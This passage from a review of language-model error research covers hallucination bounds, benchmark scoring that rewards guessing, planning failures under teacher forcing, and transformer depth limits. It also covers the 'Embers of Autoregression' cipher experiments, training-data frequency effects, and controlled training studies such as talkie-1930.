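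The bound also leaves many errors unexplained. Country capitals appear many times in any large corpus, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem sets no useful minimum error rate. The same should apply to most titles of books and articles, which appear in catalogues, CVs and reference lists. Yet models have often invented titles. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later, peer-reviewed version of the work, suggests that this may be because a neural network stores such facts poorly compared with a database.

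Kalai and Vempala's original bound also assumes that no unseen fact is much more likely than the average unseen fact. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without a regularity assumption, their bound gives no minimum once the corpus is large enough.

### How grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests don't reward abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Even guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

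"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model in advance that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A guess then has a positive expected score only if its probability of being correct is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so guessing an unknown birthday loses 2.99 points on average.

For the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way of reducing hallucinations on four models, using 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. But when the researchers subtracted a point for each error, the method raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

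The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question, and the method improved scores under both rules. However, when errors carried no penalty, they used a different prompt, which asked the model to choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The experiment shows which behaviour each scoring rule favours, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from developers' use of accuracy scores.

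### A task that next-token training can fail to teach

The hallucination bounds apply to any method that fits a model to the distribution of text, whether or not the model predicts one token at a time. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) studies a problem that comes from next-token training itself.

Their task uses a star-shaped graph, with several arms extending from a central start node. The model reads a list of the graph's edges, the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from start to goal. Only the first step is hard, because the model has to work out which arm leads to the goal. After that, each node has one edge leading onwards.

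During training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. When the model learns to predict the second node on the path, the first is already in its input, so the model only has to find the edge that starts there and copy the node at the other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner. Once the model can predict the later nodes this way, the only training signal left for learning to trace an arm comes from the first node, and that signal is too weak.

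Suppose a graph has five arms with four nodes each beyond the start. Using the cheat, the model predicts three of the four nodes correctly but has to guess the first, with a 1 in 5 chance of being right. Its accuracy per token is 80 per cent in training, but when it has to write the path itself, it reaches the goal only 20 per cent of the time. More data of the same kind would not remove the problem, because the cheat works equally well on every new graph.

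This failure is different from the one LeCun described. His argument concerns a model that predicts each token fairly well but accumulates small errors as it writes. Here, the model never learned the right probabilities for the first node. Once it has chosen an arm, it follows it without a mistake, even if it is the wrong arm. Writing one token at a time is not the obstacle, because any probability distribution over texts can be expressed as a product of next-token probabilities:

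p(x₁, …, x_n) = p(x₁) p(x₂ | x₁) … p(x_n | x₁, …, x_n₋₁).

A model with the correct probabilities could write the path from left to right, but the order affects how hard those probabilities are to learn. If the model wrote the path backwards from the goal, it would have only one possible edge to follow at each step and would not need to look ahead.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that similar failures affect other tasks that require planning. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a later study of the same task, describes a training method that hides the earlier answer tokens so the model can't use the cheat. Its successes support the explanation based on teacher forcing, but the method did not work consistently.

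It is unclear how often ordinary text creates the same trap. Next-token training does produce some ability to look ahead. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) describes research on GPT-J-6B in which simple linear probes of the model's middle layers could predict tokens two or three places ahead. This is evidence that such models represent more than the next word, but looking a few tokens ahead falls well short of planning a route.

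### A guarantee from the same objective

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, December 2025) examines whether a model with a low next-token loss also produces realistic longer passages, and proves a positive result.

Cao and Vempala's proof uses a distinguisher, a program that reads some text and the k tokens that follow it, then outputs 0 or 1. For example, it might output 1 whenever a calculation contains a mistake. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 for the model's text and for text from the training distribution. If it outputs 1 for 10 per cent of the model's calculations and none of those from the training distribution, its advantage is 0.1. They show that minimising the next-token loss can produce a model against which no distinguisher below a given size has an advantage greater than a chosen ε.

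1. Suppose some distinguisher has advantage α. Its output can be used to improve the model, by making the continuations it flags less likely. This lowers the next-token loss by at least α²/4k.
2. A slightly larger network can carry out this correction.
3. If moving to a slightly larger network lowers the best achievable loss by less than ε²/4k, then no distinguisher can have an advantage greater than ε.
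4. The loss can't fall below zero, so it can drop by this amount only a limited number of times. Most network sizes in a large enough range therefore satisfy step 3.

For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the critical drop is 0.00025 nats. With a two-token vocabulary, a model that guesses evenly has a loss of 0.693 nats, so there can be at most about 2,770 such drops. A developer who picks at random from ten times as many sizes has at least a 90 per cent chance of picking a suitable one, without needing to know what the distinguisher checks. The required size depends on k but not on the length of the document, so under these assumptions errors need not build up as a document grows.

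This is consistent with the path-finding result. A model that uses the cheat with five arms has not minimised the loss, which is still 1.61 nats on the first node. A distinguisher could also easily detect the cheat by checking whether the path ends at the goal. Cao and Vempala's theorem concerns the best network of a given size, whereas Bachmann and Nagarajan describe how ordinary training can fail to find it.

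The theorem also does not rule out a model inventing birthdays. It is about the loss over the whole distribution of text, while the hallucination bounds concern what a model can learn from a finite sample. Cao and Vempala leave open how many training examples their result would require.

The theorem is also about recurrent networks, which carry a memory forward as they read, so it does not apply directly to the transformers behind most current models. The network it guarantees is reasonably small, but the time needed to run it can grow exponentially with k. Some slowdown of this kind seems unavoidable. For example, a program can quickly check the prime factors of a large number by multiplying them, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find them. A model that could complete "The prime factors of 49990139543 are …" for numbers of any size would have to solve that problem.

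### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A model's architecture can also limit what it can do, however it is trained. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model gives each completion the same probability after either prompt. If the two prompts are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time.

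Transformers can use far more of the preceding text, but they process it through a fixed number of layers. Each layer handles all positions in parallel. This makes training fast but limits how many operations the network can do one after another before it produces a token.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) made this limit precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They assumed that the transformer's number of layers stays fixed as the input gets longer, and that its numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length. They proved that a family of circuits can simulate one pass of any such transformer. The circuits have a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows polynomially with input length, and each gate turns on when enough of its inputs are on. The problems that such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰.

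Tracking five cups through a long series of swaps is probably outside this class. If the cups start in the order A B C D E, swapping the first and third gives C B A D E, then swapping the third and fifth gives C B E D A. Most computer scientists believe that no TC⁰ circuit can do this for arbitrarily long lists of swaps, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can always give the final order in one pass.

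With a chain of thought, the model can write down the order of the cups after each swap. Each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so the text serves as memory and each pass through the network has little work to do. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows how the gain depends on the number of steps. If the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the length of the input, the transformer gains little. If it grows linearly, a transformer with a small change to its normalisation can follow any process with a fixed number of states, such as the cups. If it can grow polynomially, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In the proof, the transformer writes out the moves of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and uses attention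 to look up what the machine last wrote in each place.

The limit on a single pass concerns inputs that grow without bound. It does not rule out a transformer with many layers tracking 20 swaps in one pass, or establish the length at which a given model will fail. The positive result shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that a model will write every step correctly. Cao and Vempala cite a related 2023 result by Malach that next-token predictors can approximate any function a Turing machine can compute efficiently.

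Kalai and colleagues report a simple case in which written steps made a difference, although the main obstacle was tokenisation rather than depth. They prompted DeepSeek-V3 for the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", with instructions to reply with only a number. In ten trials it returned 2 or 3. The model's input is a few multi-letter tokens, not separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out in its chain of thought, checked each letter and produced a count of one. The two models also differ in post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing out the steps.

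## Predicting errors from what is common in the training text

Theorems about training seldom help predict which questions a particular model will get wrong. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed a less formal method that does in *Embers of Autoregression*. Autoregression means predicting each word from the ones before it, and the "embers" are the traces that this training leaves when people use a model for something else.

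### From the training problem to a prediction

The method comes from cognitive science, where researchers often explain an ability by the problem it developed to solve. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries seeds and digs them up months later, remembers places better than scrub jays, which rely much less on buried food. Someone who knew only how the two birds feed could have predicted the difference.

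To apply this to a language model, McCoy and colleagues begin by describing three things: the training task, the training distribution and the architecture. For most models these are next-word prediction, text from the Internet (including computer code) and a transformer network. They then consider what sort of solution this combination would produce. Neural networks learn statistics, and the task and the data determine which ones, namely the statistics of word sequences online. From this they derive predictions about tasks in which those statistics ought to be irrelevant:

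- A model will do better at a task that online text often illustrates than at an equally complex task that it rarely illustrates.
- A model will do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if a fixed rule determines the answer.
- The probability of the input will matter too, but less, and less often.

Sorting a list or decoding a simple cipher requires only a short procedure that works equally well on any input. A person who can move all the letters of a message back 13 places in the alphabet can also move them back two places, whether or not the message makes sense. If a model's accuracy depends on the number of places or the content of the message, the model is probably not following the procedure reliably.

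The analysis covers only pretraining. The models that McCoy and colleagues tested had also been through post-training, but the researchers conjectured that the much longer pretraining phase had shaped the models more. In the peer-reviewed version of the work, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), they note that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences. Finding the predicted effects therefore supports the analysis, but it can't show that predicting one token at a time caused them.

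### Why a likely answer is easier to produce

A model that gives the most probable output for an input is looking for the output that maximises P(output | input). By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) P(output).

The first factor on the right, the likelihood, measures how well a candidate output fits the input. The second, the prior, is the probability of that output as a piece of text, regardless of the input. The rule leaves out P(input) because it is the same for every candidate.

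In a shift cipher, the writer moves every letter forward by a fixed number of places. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". People use rot-13 online to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. Only one message fits a given piece of rot-13 text, so the true likelihood is zero for every wrong answer and the prior should have no effect. But a trained network estimates the likelihood imperfectly and leaves some probability on wrong answers, so the prior can influence which answer it gives.

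Suppose the correct word is rare, with a prior of 10⁻⁶, and the model gives it a likelihood of 0.6. A common word with similar letters has a prior of 10⁻⁴ and a likelihood of 0.05. The products are 6 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, so the wrong word comes out ahead by about 8 to 1, although the cipher text favours the right word by 12 to 1. If the common word had been correct, with the likelihoods swapped, it would have come out ahead by 1,200 to 1. Better decoding that lowered the wrong word's likelihood from 0.05 to 0.005 in the first case would put the rare word slightly ahead.

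The other two predictions concern how well the model estimates the likelihood. A model that has seen few examples of a task will estimate the likelihood poorly, so it will make more errors and rely more on the prior. A rare input should hurt performance only when the model needs to have seen that particular input before. Networks usually handle new inputs well if they resemble old ones, so McCoy and colleagues expected this effect to be weaker.

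*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) places the method at what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level, which describes the problem a system solves but not the steps it uses to solve it. The method therefore doesn't imply that a network computes a likelihood and a prior separately.

### What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got wrong

The 2023 experiments used eleven tasks and two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For tasks on whole sentences, McCoy and colleagues built three sets of sentences that differed in probability. They took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They then replaced some words with unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Finally, they shuffled all the words except the first and last. They estimated the probabilities with an older model,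 GPT-2.

Many of the tasks involve single letters, but models read tokens. To check that the tasks were fair, the researchers asked both models to spell 1,000 words that are each a single token. Both models spelled more than 99 per cent of them correctly.

These are GPT-4's accuracies in the main comparisons:

| Task | Common case | Rare case |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | likely sentence as answer: 51% | shuffled words as answer: 13% |
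| Putting reversed words back in order | likely sentence as answer: 97% | shuffled words as answer: 53% |
| Decoding Pig Latin | likely sentence as answer: 83% | shuffled words as answer: 28% |
| Joining the first letters of seven words | common word as answer: 76% | rare word as answer: 67% |
| Encoding into Pig Latin | most common variant: 42% | rare variant: 23% |
| Joining letters from seven words | first letters: 76% | second letters: 3% |
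| Sorting words | alphabetical order: 80% | reverse order: 32% |
| Calculating a linear function | (9/5)x + 32: 33% | (7/5)x + 31: 0% |
| Encoding into rot-13 | likely sentence as input: 21% | shuffled words as input: 11% |
| Recalling a public figure's birthday | often mentioned online: 99% | rarely mentioned: 23% |

The first of the two linear functions converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so web pages contain many examples of it. The second has no special use.

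The wrong answers support the derivation more strongly than the accuracies do. McCoy and colleagues took likely sentences, changed one word in each to an unlikely word with similar spelling, and encoded the result in rot-13 for the models to decode. GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed" in a sentence about names that "were chanted for security reasons", and "otters" as "others" in one about a plan to collaborate with otters. Both models produced the original, likely sentence more often than the correct one.

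GPT-4 could hardly decode messages with a shift of ten places, and its answers had little to do with them. One was the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. This also fits the derivation, because when a model has almost no information about how the input relates to the output, all candidates have a similar likelihood and the answer depends mostly on the prior, which favors famous quotations. Not every error fits the derivation, since GPT-4 once decoded "decision" as the less common word "decryption", probably because the instructions were about ciphers.

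### Separating rarity from difficulty

Rare tasks may also be harder, which could explain some of these differences. The shift ciphers are the best test of this, because all 25 shifts require the same operations. In C4, a large public collection of web text, the most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of messages with a shift of 1, 76 per cent with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. It scored below 3 per cent on every other shift, including 2. No ordinary measure of difficulty would explain why it did so much worse on a shift of 2 than on shifts of 1 and 3.

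Frequency doesn't fully explain GPT-4's performance on shift ciphers. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4, yet GPT-4 did better on shifts of one and three. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of documents than C4. Rot-13 appears mainly in forum posts, while the other two shifts appear mainly in texts that explain ciphers.

GPT-4 was also much better at sorting lists into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. Mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common in C4 as mentions of reverse alphabetical order. For lists of numbers, mentions of ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82 per cent on ascending order and 80 per cent on descending order. It therefore had no general problem with sorting backwards.

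For counting, size could also explain the errors, since longer lists are harder to count and larger numbers are generally rarer. The researchers looked for numbers that appear in text at least twice as often as one of their near neighbours, and compared accuracy on each with accuracy on the numbers one and two above and below it. Those four neighbours average to the number itself, so the comparison holds size constant. Both models still did much better on the common numbers.

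The Pig Latin comparison needs more caution. Pig Latin speakers move a word's first consonants to the end and add "-ay", so "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". The variants differ only in the syllable they add to words beginning with a vowel. McCoy and colleagues found 68 mentions of the most common syllable and 8 of the rarest in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public training corpus. Those counts are very small for estimating how often a model saw each variant.

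As predicted, the input's probability mattered less than the output's, and for most tasks it had little or no effect. The exception was birthdays, which must have been in the model's training text for it to recall them. The proofs about hallucination concern the same kind of fact.

McCoy and colleagues did not give people the tasks they gave the language models, so their experiments can't show that sensitivity to probability distinguishes the models from people. They note that people also do better on tasks they have practised and read likely sentences more easily, but suspect that people depend on probability less than the models do.

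### "Harder" does not mean "impossible"

McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder than others for LLMs, not that LLMs can't do them. To show that one task is harder than another, they only needed to test both in the same way, so they used simple prompts that asked for the answer directly. They would have needed to search more widely for a prompt that works only if they were claiming that LLMs can't do a task.

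They followed this rule when they made the absolute prediction that models would fail at a "keyboard cipher", which replaces each letter with the one to its right on a keyboard. They expected failure because models have never used a keyboard, so they gave the models a worked chain of thought to imitate. Both models scored zero. When the prompt listed the replacement for every letter, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 12 per cent. But even without the list, GPT-4 typically made about 18 errors per sentence, against the 37 that the researchers would expect from guessing the letters not shown in the example, so it had learned a good deal about keyboards from text.

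In the peer-reviewed version, McCoy and colleagues added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and found the same general pattern, with some exceptions. Claude 3 decoded several rare shifts well, which suggests that it had learned a more general method than GPT-4, though it still did best with a shift of 13. The probability of the answer made no significant difference to how well Claude 3 formed acronyms. Gemini 1.0 scored zero on the cipher whatever the answer was, so the experiment could not show whether the answer's probability affected its performance. Training text can therefore indicate which of two tasks a model will do worse on, but measuring the gap requires testing that model.

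When GPT-4 wrote out its steps, it decoded many more ciphers correctly, but it still did better with common shifts and likely answers. Letting it run computer programs, which can shift letters equally well by any amount, helped much more, although McCoy and colleagues report this only as an informal observation.

An evaluator who tested GPT-4 only on rot-13 messages in ordinary English might have wrongly concluded that it could decode shift ciphers in general, while one who tested only a shift of two might have wrongly concluded that it could not decode them at all.

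### Does training for reasoning remove the effects?

OpenAI's o1 was an early reasoning model, so its training differed from that of GPT-4. If the problem a model is trained to solve shapes its behaviour, o1 should behave differently from GPT-4. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on the preview version of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024.

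The probability of the answer still affected o1's accuracy. On shift ciphers, it scored 47 per cent on the least likely answers and 92 per cent on the most likely. Its score on the least likely answers was almost as high as GPT-4's on the most likely.

The effects of task frequency were much smaller. o1 did about equally well on the common and rare variants of five tasks in their original versions. It scored 100 per cent when joining first letters and 99.9 per cent when joining second letters, where GPT-4 had scored 76 and 3 per cent. But scores this close to 100 can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", so that o1 had to compare later letters, it sorted clearly better in alphabetical than in reverse order. In the decoding task, o1 handled the rare shift of 12 about as well as the common shift of 13 when the answer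 was a likely sentence, but it did better with 13 when the answer was less likely.

OpenAI did not show users o1's chain of thought, but it reported how many tokens the chain contained. This gave the researchers a measure of difficulty that still worked when accuracy was near its maximum. On all four tasks where they varied the answer's probability, o1 tended to use more tokens for unlikely answers. It also used far more for the rare variants of the ciphers and acronyms, even though it got nearly all of them right. On the other three tasks with common and rare variants, both variants took almost the same number of tokens.

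McCoy and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the effects that remained. First, a chain of thought is generated text, and the model may favour likely words when writing it. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy had found such effects in ordinary models that write out their steps (*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, 2024). Second, a reasoning model may consider several lines of reasoning and prefer one that ends in a plausible-looking answer. Since OpenAI did not reveal the chains of thought, the experiment could not distinguish between the two explanations.

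No one appears to have repeated these experiments directly on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. The closest evidence is in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), which compared o4-mini, a later OpenAI reasoning model, with GPT-4o, a larger model without reasoning training. o4-mini did much better, particularly on the Atbash cipher, which replaces A with Z, B with Y and so on. Atbash is similar to a shift cipher but rarer in training text, so this result fits the finding that reasoning training helps most with rare variants. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better still on these ciphers, so differences other than reasoning training must also matter. On more complex ciphers, most of the models almost never recovered the exact message.

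The o1 results therefore can't be applied directly to current models. Many current models would probably score close to 100 per cent on the original tasks, as o1 did on several, so a useful repeat would need harder versions or a measure such as token counts. Another approach is to measure the prior itself. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes an experiment in which small versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 have to name the shift behind a string of random letters. The string contains no message, so every shift is equally plausible and any consistent preference must come from the model.

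### Counting numbers in the corpus

McCoy and colleagues had to estimate frequencies from public text because OpenAI has not released GPT-4's training data. Researchers who study open models can count how often something appeared in the training data itself.

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, did this for arithmetic. They used three models that the research group EleutherAI had trained on the Pile, the largest with 6 billion parameters. They counted how often each number appears in the corpus, then asked questions such as "What is 23 times 18?" Their measure is the performance gap:

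Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%.

With two solved examples in the prompt, the largest model answered 35.9 per cent of the multiplication questions correctly. Its accuracy was 77.6 points higher for the most common numbers than for the least common, so it must have got at least 77.6 per cent right for the most common and at most 22.4 per cent for the least common. For addition, its overall accuracy was 88.2 per cent and the gap was 16.8 points. None of the numbers was truly rare, since even the least common appeared in the Pile on the order of millions of times.

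Razeghi and colleagues found that the largest model's accuracy on multiplication problems differed by more than 20 points between those involving 23 and those involving 24. They argue that a model that had learned to multiply should do about equally well on both. They conclude that evaluations of reasoning are hard to interpret without considering the pretraining data.

The gap is a correlation, however, and does not separate frequency from difficulty, because small and round numbers are common in text and also easier to multiply. Comparing 23 with 24 largely removes the effect of size, but it is only one pair. The gap also doesn't show that the model had no method for multiplying. The model could have an unreliable method that works better on familiar numbers, as the Bayesian analysis would predict.

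Another of their tasks supports this reading. When the models converted decades into years, which requires only appending a zero, the largest was almost perfect after eight examples and the gap nearly disappeared. As with o1, frequency mattered little once the model had mastered the task.

Rare terms can differ from common ones in many ways besides frequency. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that rare tokens tend to be longer and are more often capitalised, because many come from names. To isolate the effect of frequency, its experiments use only lowercase tokens and give rare and common ones the same distribution of lengths. The task is to copy a token from an earlier occurrence of a pattern. This does not require knowing what the token means, but Niu and colleagues had already found that models copy rare tokens less accurately than common ones.

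Grammar tests show how hard these effects are to interpret. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) gives models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and varies how common the words are. In one set of passive sentences, seven base models on average gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in 80.4 per cent of pairs with common words, but in only 65.8 per cent of pairs with very rare words. In another construction, accuracy rose slightly with rare words, from 86.0 to 88.6 per cent. Part of the explanation may be that a rare verb doesn't clearly allow the construction being tested. *FreqBLiMP* therefore warns against treating lower scores on rare words as a simple loss of grammatical knowledge.

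### Facts that appear only a few times

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did a similar count for facts in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They used software that recognises names and other entities to search 2.1 terabytes of training text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, and called these the relevant documents.

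Models were far more accurate on questions with many relevant documents in their training data. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of trivia questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55 per cent when there were around 10,000. The presence of a particular fact in the training data is therefore weak evidence that a model knows it.

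Counting the documents that name both a question's subject and its answer gives only a rough measure of how often the training text answers the question. In a sample of 300 such documents, 33 per cent contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 per cent contained some of it. But counts of documents that name only one of the two predict accuracy much less well. For questions whose two names appeared together fewer than five times, the number of documents naming just the subject, or just the answer, did not predict accuracy.

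Questions about obscure facts might also be harder for reasons unrelated to training. Kandpal and colleagues tested this partly by measuring how well people answered the questions when given the relevant background text. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, the reverse of the pattern in models. This suggests that the questions themselves were not harder, although the background articles on rare subjects were also shorter and easier to search.

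They then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, chose questions with varying numbers of relevant documents, deleted all of those documents, and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both did about equally badly on questions that had few. This is good evidence that the first model could answer the questions because of those documents. The size of the effect is less certain, because the deletions removed about 30 per cent of the corpus and the second model trained for 30 per cent fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general.

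Kandpal and colleagues also found that public corpora resemble one another closely. When they ranked questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, the rankings had correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. This gives some support for using C4 or the Pile as a substitute for secret training data, at least for facts. The substitution may work less well for tasks, as GPT-4's unexpectedly weak results on rot-13 suggest.

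Recall of rare facts improved with model size, but slowly. Extending the trend for BLOOM, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model might need about a quadrillion parameters to compete on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That is about 6,000 times the size of the largest model on their trend line, and it assumes that training otherwise stays the same. They considered retrieval more promising, since a model given the right document depends less on whether the fact appeared in its training data. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, still describes failures on rarely mentioned knowledge as persistent, even though larger models have raised average performance.

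Tasks are harder to count than facts because the same task can appear in many forms. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) avoids this problem by adding artificial tasks to the pretraining data of OLMo, an open model, at chosen frequencies. One is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The larger models learned tasks that were too rare in the data for the smaller ones to learn. How often a task must appear for a model to learn it therefore depends on the model, and a task that was too rare for one generation of models may be learnable by the next.

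### Answers and procedures

Counting the wrong thing in the training text can lead to wrong predictions. A model can learn Dante's birthplace only if some document contained it, but it might multiply two numbers that never appeared together if it learned how to multiply from other documents.

Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, investigated which training documents influence a model's answers to reasoning questions and to factual ones. They estimated how much each document affected the probability of a particular output, which avoids retraining the model without each document in turn. They examined two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from the pretraining data. The questions covered three simple kinds of mathematical reasoning, with factual questions for comparison.

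For factual questions, the models relied on a mostly different set of documents each time. For reasoning questions, a document that influenced the answer to one question often influenced others of the same type in a similar way, even though the numbers and answers differed. A document that only contained one of the answers would be unlikely to help with the others. The most influential documents often showed how to solve such problems, for instance with a formula or a piece of code. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying a general strategy learned from many worked examples rather than retrieving stored answers.

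The sample was small compared with the full pretraining data, so documents outside it may have contained the answers. Influence estimates are also approximations, and the problems were simple. But the result is evidence against the common claim that a model can't solve a problem unless its training data contained the solution.

Learning procedures from documents is also compatible with the frequency effects, since a model may learn a procedure this way and still carry it out less reliably on unfamiliar numbers. If few documents demonstrate the procedure, the model may not learn it at all, which would explain GPT-4's failure on a shift of two. The difference between texts that explain a procedure and texts that only use it could even account for the odd result on rot-13, though nobody appears to have tested this. Texts that explain ciphers tend to use shifts of one and three, and one such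 explanation may teach a model more than many forum posts that contain only the encoded text.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) provides some experimental support for the importance of procedures. In its experiments, training models first on abstract, structured data with no real-world content improved what they later learned from ordinary language, code or mathematics. This shows that practice with procedures can help, but not that models normally acquire their reasoning this way.

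Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, argue that models extrapolate from patterns in their training data and that the prompt directs which patterns they use. This view would account for both kinds of evidence. Their example is the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". In ordinary text, the most likely continuation of "8 + 3 =" is 11, but a model that has picked up the pattern in the examples, which is to add the numbers and then add one, answers 12. The prompt can therefore change which answer is likely, so what is common in the training text doesn't determine a model's answer on its own.

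They also argue that models lack advanced reasoning of the human kind and that their abilities are predictable. This is a position, not an experimental result, and it can be made to fit any outcome, because one can say that a task was close enough to the training data to extrapolate if the model succeeds and that it was not if the model fails. The view yields predictions only if researchers specify in advance which tasks are close enough. McCoy and colleagues did this by estimating frequencies and probabilities from text, so their predictions could have been proved wrong.

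### Searching open training data

To check whether a model could have copied an answer, researchers need to search its training data. Infini-gram indexes very large collections of text so that they can look up how often a sequence of tokens appears. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) uses it with OLMo, whose training corpus, Dolma, is public. The study creates versions of four tasks, including counting and applied mathematics, with rarer names and numbers or less common formats. It then examines the chain of thought token by token for signs that the model is reproducing familiar text instead of working from the question.

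This is possible with only a few models. According to the study, only OLMo and Pythia had training data that were both fully open and indexed in this way, and Pythia solved fewer than 5 per cent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Studies of how reasoning depends on training text therefore have to use models much less capable than the best ones.

If a search finds the model's exact words in the training corpus, the model may have memorised them, or it may have produced the same short phrase independently. If the search finds nothing, the corpus may still contain the same solution in different words or in another language. An exact search is most useful for long, distinctive passages, which a model is unlikely to reproduce by chance. To trace a problem-solving method, which may appear in thousands of documents with no phrase in common, researchers still need influence estimates or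 experiments that change the training data.

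## Training models on known data to see what they learn

Researchers who train a model themselves can change one part of its data, train again and compare the results, rather than working backwards from a finished model's behaviour to its data. Kandpal and colleagues did this by deleting the documents relevant to certain trivia questions, which gave them much stronger evidence than their correlations had.

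The drawback of this method is that the largest models cost too much to train repeatedly for an experiment, so controlled runs usually use much smaller ones. If a small model learns something from a corpus, the corpus was enough to teach it, and a larger model trained the same way would probably learn it too. If the small model fails, the corpus may still be enough for a larger one. Larger versions of OLMo learned planted tasks that were too rare for smaller versions to learn. Many researchers can also afford only one run per condition, so a small difference between two models may come from chance, such as their random starting weights.

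### A model from 1930 and its twin

Developers of vintage language models train them only on text written before a chosen year, so anything later should be new to the model. The largest example appears to be talkie-1930, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford described in *Introducing talkie* (2026). It has 13 billion parameters, and its corpus contains 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law.

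Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of Talkie with the same architecture and amount of computation, but on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The two models did about equally well on tests of language understanding and numeracy, which suggests that a model of this size doesn't need the web to acquire those skills. Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, but many of the questions were about things that nobody knew in 1930. Removing those questions roughly halved the gap.

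The remaining half is harder to explain, because the two corpora differ in more than date. Levine and colleagues suspect that they also cover different subjects, and that errors in the scanned text lowered talkie's performance. Software had to transcribe every page from paper, and in one sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* it rendered "Emerald City" as "Emerald Cit4". Levine and colleagues measured the effect of such errors by training models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. With the same amount of computation, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions achieved only 30 per cent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Contamination may also have improved the twin's performance.

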